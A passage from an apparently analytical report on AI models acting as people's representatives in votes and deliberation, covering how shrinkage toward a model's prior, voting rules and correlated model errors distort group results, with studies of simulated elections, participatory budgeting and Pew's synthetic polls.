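The average barely moves because the prior happens to be close to it. The vote changes completely because the opponents were near the threshold and the prior was on the other side. With a prior above 0.5, shrinkage can turn opponents into supporters but can't turn supporters into opponents, so the resulting errors never cancel. (Random variation between runs would add errors in both directions.)

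The vote is also sensitive to small changes in λ near 0.5. At λ = 0.49, sixty votes would be wrong, but at 0.51 the opponents' representatives would express just under 0.5 and every vote would be correct. A slightly longer interview that raised λ from 0.49 to 0.51 could therefore correct all sixty votes, while the same increase from 0.3 to 0.32 would correct none.

With λ = 0.4, the representatives' average is the same as if the 100 parents had spoken for themselves and 150 imaginary strangers, all with the view 0.6, had joined them. Adding more parents doesn't dilute the strangers' influence, because each new parent's representative also adds the equivalent of 1.5 strangers.

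### Medians and budgets

The median does not depend on how far away an extreme answer is. Suppose five parents think children should get a smartphone at 11, 12, 13, 14 and 16. The median is 13 and the average is 13.2. If the last parent's representative answers 18 by mistake, the average rises to 13.6 but the median stays at 13. If instead the middle parent's representative answers 15, the average also rises to 13.6, and the median moves to 14. An error changes the median only if it moves an answer from one side of the median to the other, or if the middle answer is wrong.

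This protects the group from a few wildly inaccurate representatives but not from shrinkage. When everyone has the same λ and prior, the answers stay in the same order, and the median shrinks toward the prior just as each individual's view does. In the table, the median moves five times as far as the average because the median parent's view was further from the prior than the average view was.

A budget rule has no threshold, so a small change in the submitted numbers makes only a small change in the allocation. But the effect of shrinkage still depends on what people submit. In the table, shrinkage moves £216 when each parent proposes a division of the money and the association averages the proposals. It moves £5,400 when each parent votes yes or no and the association splits the money by votes, because shrinkage has already changed some of the votes. An association that plans to use representatives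 would do better to collect amounts than votes, at least when many people are near the threshold.

### Rankings

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for voting rules that give the same ranking on people's predicted preferences as on their true ones. They worked with a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees had each made about 100 choices between two organisations that might receive a donation. For every new donation, the system predicts how each person would rank the possible organisations, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The models predicted about 90% of individual comparisons correctly.

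The *Borda count* gives an option no points for each ranking that puts it last, one point for each that puts it second to last, and so on. Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option leads another by a large enough average score, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that there is no such guarantee for rules based on pairwise majorities. These rules order each pair of options by which one most voters prefer, and use the resulting overall order if it is consistent.

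An example adapted from Kahng and colleagues' proof shows how random noise that is the same for everybody can still favour one side. Suppose the school association has five options. Of 100 parents, 52 rank the lockers first and the counsellor second, while 48 rank the counsellor first and the lockers last, so the lockers win the pairwise vote by 52 to 48. Suppose also that the model reverses neighbouring options 10% of the time. Under the noise model that Kahng and colleagues use, it then reverses the top and bottom options only about 0.05% of the time. It therefore gets the preference wrong for about a tenth of the lockers' supporters and almost none of the counsellor's, and support for the lockers falls to 46.8%, as in the earlier example. Almost all the errors go against the lockers because only their supporters rank the two options close together.

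The Borda count avoids this reversal partly because it would not choose the lockers even from the parents' true rankings, which give the lockers 52 × 4 = 208 points and the counsellor 52 × 3 + 48 × 4 = 348. Someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win will not see that as an improvement. The guarantee also assumes that the model's errors about different people are independent. If the model tends to put the lockers one place too low for every parent, their average score drops by a point however many parents there are.

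Work on choosing common-ground statements also gives some support to the Borda count. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares voting rules by how well the winning statement withstands objections from groups of voters, with larger groups having a stronger veto. Among the standard rules, the Borda count did best and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worst. The comparison tests fairness to groups rather than tolerance for error, but it suggests that choosing Borda for its tolerance of error involves less of a trade-off with fairness.

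### Consensus statements and the people who lose

A mediator that writes a consensus statement must decide which concerns are common enough to include, so it applies an implicit threshold. Suppose it includes any concern raised by at least 20 of 100 representatives, each speaking for one parent. If 25 parents worry about identity checks and each of their representatives mentions the worry with probability 0.7, it will be mentioned 17.5 times on average, and the statement will usually omit it. At the same rate, a concern shared by 80 parents will be mentioned 56 times on average and stay in. The smaller group's concern is usually left out even though the representatives are equally faithful to both groups.

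The mediator in the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues disregarded outlying critiques even when people wrote them. Shrinkage can remove the outliers before they reach the mediator, so a mediator designed to accommodate unusual views would receive none.

Shrinkage moves the group result towards the prior, so people on the prior's side of the true result gain and people on the other side lose. Minorities therefore do not always lose, and in the table the losers were the majority of sixty.

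Minorities lose influence when the model represents them less accurately than the majority. Suppose 80 parents hold a view of 0.3 and 20 hold a view of 0.9, so that the average is 0.42, and the model's prior is 0.4. If λ is 0.5 for everybody, the representatives' average is 0.41, close to the true average. But if λ is 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, the majority's representatives express 0.32, the minority's express 0.50, and the average falls to 0.356. Each member of the minority then has a quarter of the influence of someone in the majority. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people without moderate views, which makes this pattern plausible, although they did not estimate λ for different groups.

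The minority in this example would have lost a yes-or-no vote anyway. But because its twenty representatives sound undecided, the group can't see that twenty parents feel strongly, and so loses a reason to look for a compromise.

### Why more representatives don't remove a shared bias

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of large groups. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it, and they vote independently. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

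The only correct answer in a preference vote is the result the people themselves would have produced. But the hope that errors will cancel in a large group of representatives relies on the same assumption of independence.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List explain that this assumption requires the fact in question to be the latest common cause of the votes, with nothing shared between it and the voters. In a courtroom, all the jurors hear the same testimony, and if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. Representatives built on one model also share causes that come between the people's views and the votes, including the model's weights, the interview script and the software that summarises the answers.

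Even if we take each question separately and treat the model's bias on it as given, the theorem does not apply to every question. The remaining errors could then be independent, but on some questions the bias will be strong enough to make the typical representative wrong, and a larger group will make the wrong result more certain. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes this as a fundamental tension between the voters' independence and their competence. If a shared bias is strong enough to reverse one decision in five, the chance of the right result approaches 80% as the group grows, rather than 100%.

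Even a weak correlation between representatives' errors matters in a large group. Suppose people answer on a 100-point scale, and each representative's error has two parts. One part is shared by all representatives on a question and has a standard deviation of 5 points across questions. The other is individual and has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 representatives, the individual part of the average shrinks to 2 points, and the typical total error is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points. Increasing the group to 10,000 only reduces the total to 5.0, because averaging does not reduce the shared part.

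The correlation between two representatives' errors here is 25 / (25 + 400), or only 0.06, which would be easy to overlook in a test of individuals. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent voters:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

However large *N* becomes, *N*_eff stays below 1/ρ. In this example a million representatives estimate the average about as well as 17 independent ones.

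Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured much stronger correlations. They had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet against one another on which of two answers to a factual question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and its accuracy stayed about the same with 5 to 40 copies.

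Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In two models that differed only in whether they had been trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, the correlation was 0.80 with this training and 0.56 without it. In a larger pair, it was 0.75 with the training and 0.47 without. Using different model families reduced the correlation to about 0.40, and giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44.

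These figures probably overstate the problem for AI representatives. Begin and colleagues' copies all answered the same factual questions without personas, whereas a good persona should make representatives differ for good reasons. The questions were also about popular misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to fail together.

Switching suppliers may not help much, though. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated between 0.74 and 0.82 across 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation arises without any shared bias, because sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when something they all considered unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and that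 this depends, for instance, on whether one allows for some questions being harder than others.

Evidence from panels of models that judge other models' answers is harder to explain away, because researchers compared the accuracy of majority votes directly with the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been.

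For representatives, the error that matters is the average signed error on each question, which is how far the representatives as a whole lean to one side of the people. The best way to find it is to ask some of the people. In the example above, comparing 400 randomly chosen people's own answers with their representatives' would measure the shared error with a standard error of about 1 point (20 / √400). The group could then subtract the shared error from the average of all 10,000 representatives' answers. A few hundred human answers would improve the result more than any number of additional representatives.

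If nobody can be asked, the group could at least require a wider margin. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes a decision should need when a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no. A school association could similarly treat 52% support among representatives as undecided and have the parents vote.

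### What people choose to reveal

So far λ has been a property of the model and its information. People also influence it by deciding how much to tell their representatives, and that decision may depend on what others do. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two members of a team, Alice and Bob:

- Each member has a preference, a single number. Write *d* for its distance from the model's prior, positive on one side and negative on the other.
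- Each chooses how much to reveal, α, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- The representative expresses λ(α)*d* on average. The weight λ rises with α, from 0 to 1, with diminishing returns.
- Revealing costs time and privacy. The cost rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at α = 1, so nobody reveals everything.
- The team decision, *D*, is the average of what the two representatives express.
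- Each member's loss is (*d* − *D*)² plus the cost of revealing.

In their numerical examples, λ(α) = α and the cost is −ln(1 − α). Setting the derivative of Alice's loss to zero gives the point at which she stops:

*d*(*d* − *D*) = 1 / (1 − α).

The left side is her benefit from revealing slightly more, and the right side is the extra effort it takes. The benefit grows with the gap between her preference and the decision. If Bob's preference is on the opposite side of the prior from hers, everything he reveals moves the decision away from her preference and gives her more reason to reveal more herself. If they are on the same side, what he reveals moves the decision closer to her preference, so she can reveal less.

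Suppose Alice and Bob both have *d* = 3. Solving the equation gives α = 0.67 for each, and the decision is 2, although both want 3. They free-ride on each other, so the decision is a compromise between their shared preference and the model's prior. If they could make a binding agreement to minimise their combined losses, each would reveal more, with α = 0.76.

If instead Alice has *d* = 3 and Bob has *d* = −3, each reveals 0.89, with twice the privacy loss of the like-minded pair. The decision is 0, the midpoint between them. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the representatives reproduce the decision the two would have made in person. But the decision would also have been 0 if neither had revealed anything. Both give up a lot of privacy for disclosures that cancel out, and neither can stop first because the decision would then move toward the other's preference.

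Chen and colleagues prove that using representatives never reduces the team's combined loss from the decision itself, excluding the costs of revealing and taking part, but one member can still gain. Suppose Alice has *d* = 3 and Bob has *d* = 1. Bob decides that revealing anything isn't worthwhile, and Alice reveals 0.81. In person they would have settled on 2, but their representatives settle on 1.22. Bob's loss from the decision falls from 1 to 0.05, while Alice's rises from 1 to 3.17, and she also bears all the cost of revealing. Bob gains because the model's default assumptions resemble his views.

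In this example, using representatives still lowers the pair's combined total loss if taking part directly would add more than about 1.45 to each person's loss. Alice might reasonably object to judging by the combined loss, since most of the reduction goes to Bob.

The game is theoretical, with no data to support it, and it omits an obvious strategy because members can withhold information but can't lie. Under an averaging rule, Alice could falsely tell her representative that she wants 6, which might take less effort than a long and honest interview. The game also assumes that both members know each other's preferences and the model's prior, which few users of a platform like Habermolt would know.

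Free-riding should get worse in larger groups. With *n* members, each representative moves the average by only 1/*n*, so the left side of the equation becomes (2/*n*) × *d*(*d* − *D*). If 100 people have preferences between −3 and 3, this gain never exceeds 0.36, but it would have to be at least 1 to justify revealing the first bit. Nobody reveals anything, so the decision is the model's prior. Real people have other reasons to talk to their agents, such as wanting to be heard, but a platform that relies on long voluntary interviews will probably get less effort from them for a city-wide decision than for one between two parents.

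### When unequal influence helps

Giving some people more weight than others doesn't always make a group result worse, as work on *proxy voting* shows. In proxy voting, people who don't vote transfer their votes to someone who does. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies a large population in which only a few randomly chosen people are available to vote. Everyone else picks the active voter whose position is nearest to her own, and each active voter's weight is the share of the population that follows her.

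Suppose people's preferred policies are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the population's median and mean are both 5, and three people with positions 1, 2 and 6 turn up. With equal weights, their median is 2 and their mean is 3. With proxies, the voter at 1 also votes for everyone below 1.5, or 15% of the population. The voter at 2 represents the 25% between 1.5 and 4, and the voter at 6 represents the remaining 60%. The weighted median is 6 and the weighted mean is 4.25, both closer to 5 than the equal-weight results.

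Cohensius and colleagues prove that when positions lie on a line, proxies never move the median further from the population's true median. At least half the population is at or above the true median, and all of these people follow either the active voter nearest to it or someone higher. The same holds in the other direction, so the weighted median is always the position of the active voter nearest to the true median. Weighting can make the mean less accurate in a particular sample, but Cohensius and colleagues also prove that proxies improve it on average when opinions are spread evenly. Simulations with other common distributions gave similar results.

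The theory is less favourable when people vote on many separate yes-or-no issues. If each person has a fixed tendency to disagree with the majority and the issues are otherwise independent, nearly everyone who usually sides with the majority follows the active voter who disagrees with it least, which makes her a dictator. Following her still beats an ordinary vote when very few people are active or opinions are nearly evenly split, because one highly typical person may then match the majority better than a small committee. On real data, including ballots from a French presidential election, influence was spread among several voters, and proxies improved the results except in some very small samples.

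Weighting by followers works because the weights reflect how many people hold each view. The unequal influence that shrinkage creates is unrelated to that number, since a person's λ depends on how well the model represents her views. The results also assume that the active voters are a random sample, that they report their positions honestly, and that everyone else follows the active voter whose position is closest to their own.

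The last assumption could fail if an AI agent chose the proxy for an absent parent from its notes about her. Suppose the three active voters are the same, but the agents' estimates of people's views shrink towards a prior of 2 with λ = 0.4. The agent of someone at 6 then estimates her view as 3.6 and picks the voter at 2 instead of the one who shares her view exactly. As a result, the voter at 2 represents 62.5% of the population, and the weighted median returns to 2.

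## Evidence from simulated votes and opinion polls

Whether representatives' errors cancel depends on which errors language models make. To measure these errors, researchers describe real voters to a model, have it vote or answer a poll as each of them, and compare its choices with theirs. In several of these studies, the models predicted the overall result more accurately than individual ballots, but the overall result can be accurate despite large errors about particular groups.

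### Three presidential elections

Qi and colleagues simulated the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 with data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They included every respondent who had complete data and reported voting for one of the two main candidates, which came to 3,793 people for 2012, 1,978 for 2016 and 5,141 for 2020. Each persona gave the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not their party identification, which would have made the vote much easier to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B then named the candidate each person would vote for.

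Besides individual accuracy, the researchers measured the following error for each group *r*:

misrepresentation error = | predicted Democratic share in *r* − reported Democratic share in *r* |.

If half the men in the sample voted Democratic and the model puts the figure at 40%, the error for men is 10 points.

In 2020, Claude was right about 84.8% of voters, and its overall Democratic share was 3.1 points too low. These figures imply that it misclassified about 9% of all voters as voting Republican and 6% as voting Democratic, so most of its errors cancelled in the total. They cancelled much less within groups. Claude's Democratic share was 10.6 points too low for men, 3.5 points too high for women, and 10.8 points too low for people with at most a high school education. The errors for these three groups went in the same direction in all three elections, and Claude's gap between men and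 women was about three times the real one. Llama also underestimated Democratic support among men and less educated voters in all three.

Errors by race were less consistent. The largest was for Native Americans in 2020. Both models overestimated their Democratic share by about 14 points, but the sample included only 89 Native Americans. Both models were within a point for Black voters that year.

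A model can therefore get the national total right and still be wrong about an electorate with a different mix of people. If Claude made the same errors for men and women as it did for 2020 in a trade union where 80% of members are men, its simulated total for the union would be about 8 points too low.

### Changing the persona or the instructions

Given only a person's gender, Claude assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other, although the real gap between men and women in the sample was about 5.5 points. The other five facts in the persona weakened this stereotype but did not remove it. The researchers therefore left out one fact at a time, using the 2020 data. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, for the groups that the omitted fact defines.

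| Left out | Model | Largest group error | Average group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Claude | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Gender | Llama | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | Claude | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
| Education | Llama | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Race | Claude | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |
| Race | Llama | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Leaving gender out of the persona significantly reduced the largest error for both models, and leaving out education did so for Claude. Leaving out race significantly raised the average error for both models. Without race, Claude's simulated Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low. Individual accuracy never fell significantly, so a developer checking only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one persona over another.

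Removing gender from the persona brought Claude's gap between men and women closer to the real one but made its overall total less accurate, which the table doesn't show directly. Without gender, the gap was only 1.3 times the real one, yet the errors for the two groups still averaged 5.4 points. This is possible only if both errors were in the same direction, so Claude's overall total must have been about 5 points off, compared with 3 when the persona included gender.

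Qi and colleagues queried each model five times per voter and took the majority answer, but this didn't help. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, so taking the majority changed almost nothing. Llama's answers varied more, but its largest error by race didn't change significantly.

Taking each member's majority answer across repeated runs can make a group's total less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group voted Democratic and the model gives each member a 60% chance of having done so. A single run per member will put the group's Democratic share at about 60%. With enough runs, the majority answer will be "Democrat" for everyone, and the share will be 100%. Averaging the runs avoids this problem, but in the experiment it changed group errors by at most 1.5 points.

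Instructing Claude to be fair did more harm than good. The researchers told the models to consider individual factors and to "avoid systematically under-representing" the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. Claude's largest error by race rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020, though the 25.8 again comes from the 89 Native American voters. The instruction implies that a community has a shared preference, so it may have encouraged the stereotyping it was meant to prevent. Most of the gender error also remained.

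A longer prompt, which separated evidence about the individual from concern for the community, reduced the error in Llama's overall total from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 points in 2016. But it did so by moving all groups towards the Democrats, and men and less educated voters still came out 5 to 12 points too Republican.

This design can provide evidence about individuals because it compares each predicted vote with the same person's reported vote. However, the persona has only six facts, and Claude almost always predicts the same vote for two people who share them. The 85% figure also needs a baseline. A rule that assigned liberals to the Democrat and conservatives to the Republican would be right about many of these voters, and Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-3's predictions on a 2016 election survey were less accurate than the item mean. The models may also have memorized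 how each group voted, since newspapers and researchers published those figures widely.

### Better totals than ballots

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), two of whom later worked on the three-election study, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Generative AI voting*. They simulated the same three elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects the city should fund (*participatory budgeting*). The Aarau personas included people's own priorities, such as green projects or facilities for the elderly, taken from surveys linked to the ballots. The researchers tested six language models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B.

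The researchers compared a person's choice with a model's by breaking both into comparisons between pairs of options and counting how many agreed. Individual agreement was 84.5% in the US elections, where voters had two options. It was 28.0% for a hypothetical budget vote in a survey before the real Aarau vote, and only 5.7% for the real vote, which had a long list of projects.

The group results agreed much better, especially under certain voting rules. The researchers compared three rules for turning ballots into a list of funded projects:

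- *Utilitarian greedy* funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that still fits the budget, and so on.
- *Equal shares* divides the budget equally among the voters, whose shares can pay only for projects they voted for. A project wins if its supporters have enough money left between them.
- *Phragmén's rule* is another proportional method, which aims to balance representation between groups of voters.

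The models' group results agreed with the human ones 69.9% of the time on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, well above the rate under the greedy rule.

An example shows how a rule can produce this difference. Suppose 90 parents have £9,000 to spend. Lockers cost £9,000 and have 46 supporters, a garden costs £2,000 and has 44, and bicycle racks cost £2,000 and have 40. The greedy rule funds only the lockers. If the parents' representatives make four mistakes, missing three supporters of the lockers and adding one to the garden, the rule funds the garden first. The lockers no longer fit the remaining budget, so the rule funds the racks instead.

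Equal shares gives each parent £100. The lockers' supporters have only £4,600 between them, so the lockers lose in either case. The garden and the racks win both times, and the garden needs only 20 supporters, so it would win even if the model missed more than half of the parents who support it.

Majumdar and colleagues give much the same explanation. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to keep winning when the ballots change. When the researchers removed 80% of the real Aarau voters, equal shares still funded 84% of the original winners. If the results change so little when most voters are missing, they will also change little when many votes are wrong. The high agreement is therefore evidence about the rule as much as about the models. A shuffling test would show how much the models contributed.

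Equal shares also funds more projects than the greedy rule, which makes agreement easier. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, its advantage shrank by more than a quarter but remained statistically significant.

The models' choices also varied more with the format of the ballot than people's did. When the researchers compared each voter's choices across formats, such as approving projects or distributing points among them, people's choices were 97% consistent and the models' between 71% and 76%. A model representing someone could therefore support a project on one kind of ballot and not on another, even though that person's view hadn't changed.

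In another test, the researchers removed the ballots of people who resembled typical non-voters and had a model vote for them. Of 252 voters, 126 showed little political engagement. When GPT-3.5 voted for 94 of these, it recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than when it voted for randomly chosen voters. This is encouraging for representing absent people, but everyone in the test had voted. People who stay at home may differ from voters with similar survey answers, and they leave no ballots to compare with the model's.

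### How both results can be true

The budget vote study measures whether the right projects win, while the election study measures whether each group's vote share is right. A project with a comfortable margin can still win despite a 10-point error in its estimated support among men, but an error of that size would count against the model in the election study.

Some errors also cancel in the national total but not in the totals for each group. The same model makes men too Republican and women too Democratic, so these errors partly offset each other nationally, but the men's total remains too Republican. Qi and colleagues accept the earlier result with the qualification that aggregation cancels out inconsistent errors about individuals, but not errors that are systematic within a group.

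The errors in Aarau were also partly systematic. Majumdar and colleagues found that support for projects for the elderly predicted a poorer match between a person's ballot and the model's. If a city asked the models representing its residents which services older people need, the answer could be wrong even though the same models had picked nearly the right list of projects.

Agreement on the winners may be enough for someone designing a voting rule. It is much weaker evidence that the system represents each voter, because the winners can be the same even if representatives cast each other's votes.

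### Student ballots in Zurich

An earlier budgeting experiment, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), shows how personas affect individual ballots. It used data from 180 university students in Zurich who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible city projects. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B voted on the same list, with and without personas. The personas stated each student's district, how much the student cared about transport, nature and culture, and how much a project's location, type and cost mattered to them. Both models are obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

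The researchers measured the similarity of two ballots as the number of projects on both, divided by the number on at least one. Two five-project ballots with two projects in common have a similarity of 2/8, or 0.25. Personas raised the average similarity between a student's ballot and the model's from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for Llama 2. Two random ballots of five would score about 0.13, so Llama 2 without personas was barely better than chance. GPT-4 with personas picked about two of a student's five projects.

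The personas also improved the group's ranking of projects. For GPT-4, the correlation between the model's ranking and the students' rose from 0.39 to 0.54. On the measure used, 0.54 means that about 77% of project pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

Yang and colleagues conclude, however, that personas made the models' votes more self-interested than people's. Students gave nearly half of their votes to projects that matched their own district and interests, and GPT-4 with personas gave a larger share. A student from the north who likes transport may still vote for a playground across town because other people need it. The personas did not mention such concerns, and GPT-4 treated what they did mention as the main reasons for voting.

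In this error, the model gives too much weight to something true about the voter, rather than making the voter more like the average person. Claude did the same with gender in the presidential elections. A longer persona could reduce the problem if it covered the voter's other motives, but an interviewer who asks only what someone wants for herself is unlikely to hear about them.

The models' ballots also varied less than the students'. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved from 2 to all 24, while the number GPT-4 approved stayed in a narrow range around 5. Without personas, GPT-4 also strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because of a stereotype about students. Personas spread its votes more widely across types of project.

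Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, also produced more variety. In runs without personas, raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the average dissimilarity between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 and barely changed the group ranking. However, random variation can improve distributional fidelity but not individual fidelity.

The order of the list also affected the results. When the researchers reversed it, Llama 2's ranking of the projects was slightly negatively correlated with its original ranking. The model gave a plausible reason for each vote in either order, so someone who read a single ballot would not have noticed the problem.

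### Learning from choices in Brazil

The models in these three studies were not trained on people's votes. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned theirs on political choices that volunteers made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers repeatedly chose between two proposals from the programmes of the main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals.

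The researchers turned each choice into a training example. The prompt gave the participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, followed by the two proposals, and the model was trained to predict which one the participant had picked. A second version reversed the order of the proposals, because models tend to favour a position in the list. The researchers trained an adapter for each of six language models on half of the participants and tested it on the other half. Guessing would have scored 50%. Llama 2 7B predicted 76.7% of the new participants' choices, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each predicted about 70%.

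The baseline was a party-line rule, which assumes that people on the left always choose proposals from Lula's programme and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme over one that wasn't in it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80%. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

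This shows that the models learned more than party loyalty, but not that they learned about individuals. Some proposals are popular with almost everyone, so a baseline like the item mean that always picked the proposal more training participants liked might also beat the party line. In this part of the study, the models also weren't given any of the test participants' other choices, so they couldn't distinguish two people with the same demographics.

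The evidence about totals is more useful. The researchers wanted to estimate each proposal's *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people chose it:

*W*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼᵢ),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. They took a random sample of the participants, trained a model on it, and added the model's predictions for a fifth of the people outside the sample. With a sample of 5%, the real choices alone accounted for about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding the predictions raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, and for samples above about 30% the predictions no longer helped much.

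Small samples gained so much because their win rates were noisy. Five per cent of the participants is about 13 people, who made some 430 choices, so each of the 67 proposals appeared in only about 13 comparisons. A single unusual choice could therefore move a proposal's win rate by nearly 8 points. Adding predictions for another 50 people reduces this noise, even if many of the predictions are wrong about the individual. Predicting further choices by people already in the sample helped even more, probably because the model could use some of their earlier choices.

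The target in this test was the full group of 267 volunteers, not the people of Brazil. The volunteers included more liberals than conservatives, and adding predictions to a random sample of them can't correct for who volunteered. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Anyone extending this method to a whole country would have to check whether the errors about conservatives tended in one direction.

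*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first of the three researchers, reprints the study with the same models and main results. It adds work on simulated political parties, but no new test of how well current models predict these voters' choices. Gudiño-Rosero still concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

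### Pew's synthetic polls

Opinion polls cover many topics, so they can reveal errors that don't show up in a familiar two-party election. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a large test in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). Pew created digital twins of members of its survey panel and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer as these twins on three questionnaires that the panel had completed in January, March and April 2026. The topics ranged from military action in Venezuela and Iran to sleep habits.

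On average, the share of twins who gave a particular answer differed from the share of real people who did by 12.4 percentage points. The errors for the three surveys were 11.3, 14.7 and 11.2 points. The groups with the largest errors included Republicans, with an average of 16.1 points, and Black adults, with 15.1. Errors were also large for people who hadn't attended college (13.6) and those who rarely or never use the internet. The smallest error among the groups in Pew's main comparison was still 11.9 points, for college graduates.

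The error for Democrats was 13.6 points, so the errors for both parties were larger than the error for the public as a whole. Some of these errors must have cancelled in the total, but most did not. Claude's result for the 2020 election was much better, with an overall error of about 3 points. Voting follows ideology closely, and the persona included ideology, but a person's view of trade with China is harder to guess from the facts in a persona.

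When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of the twins said China. Only 42% of the real panel did, while 10% said the United States, 24% said both equally and 19% weren't sure. The twins showed almost none of this disagreement. Pew Research Center found that 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents in the three surveys.

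Within groups, views that were common among people were often nearly universal among their twins. Among Democrats, 86% of twins said that billionaires' fortunes are bad for the country, compared with 45% of people. Similarly, 97% of Hispanic twins but only 42% of Hispanic adults said they were likely to follow the World Cup. The figures for everyone else were fairly close (22% and 25%). As with gender in the elections, the model greatly exaggerated modest differences between groups.

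Pew modelled real individuals, but its published comparisons are between shares of people. These can show that some twins answered differently from the people they represent, but can't confirm that any particular twin answered correctly. On the China question, at least 56% of the twins must have answered differently, ignoring the weights that pollsters apply to make a sample representative.

### The same people, two models

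Pew also ran the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using the same 6,700 panel members. It reports similar average errors for the two models, 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, but their individual results often differed.

| | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Say most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
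| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans who say their party's members of Congress must support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |
| Republicans who strongly oppose sending troops to Venezuela | 43% | 72% | 66% |

Opus tended to choose answers in the middle of a scale, while GPT-5.1 tended to choose those at the ends. A party strategist using the Opus twins would conclude that Republicans are fairly independent of Trump, while one using the GPT-5.1 twins would conclude that they are fervently loyal. Both sets of twins represent the same people, so the difference comes from the choice of model. Pew ran Opus with little reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so the average error may well have fallen. Even so, models could still disagree about particular questions.

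Averaging the two models' estimates would sometimes have helped. The average for very strong approval among Trump voters is 67%, close to the real 65%. But the average for strong opposition to sending troops is 69%, compared with 43% among real Republicans, because both models' estimates were too high.

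## Evidence from deliberation by AI representatives

An AI representative only has to give one answer in a vote, but in a deliberation it also has to give the person's reasons, respond to other participants, and change its position only when the person would. The last of these is the hardest to check, because an agent's notes rarely show what would change the person's mind.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents start with the opinions of the people they represent, and whether what they read from one another affects their conclusions. Agents must meet both conditions to show how a real public would deliberate.

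### 640 Korean personas

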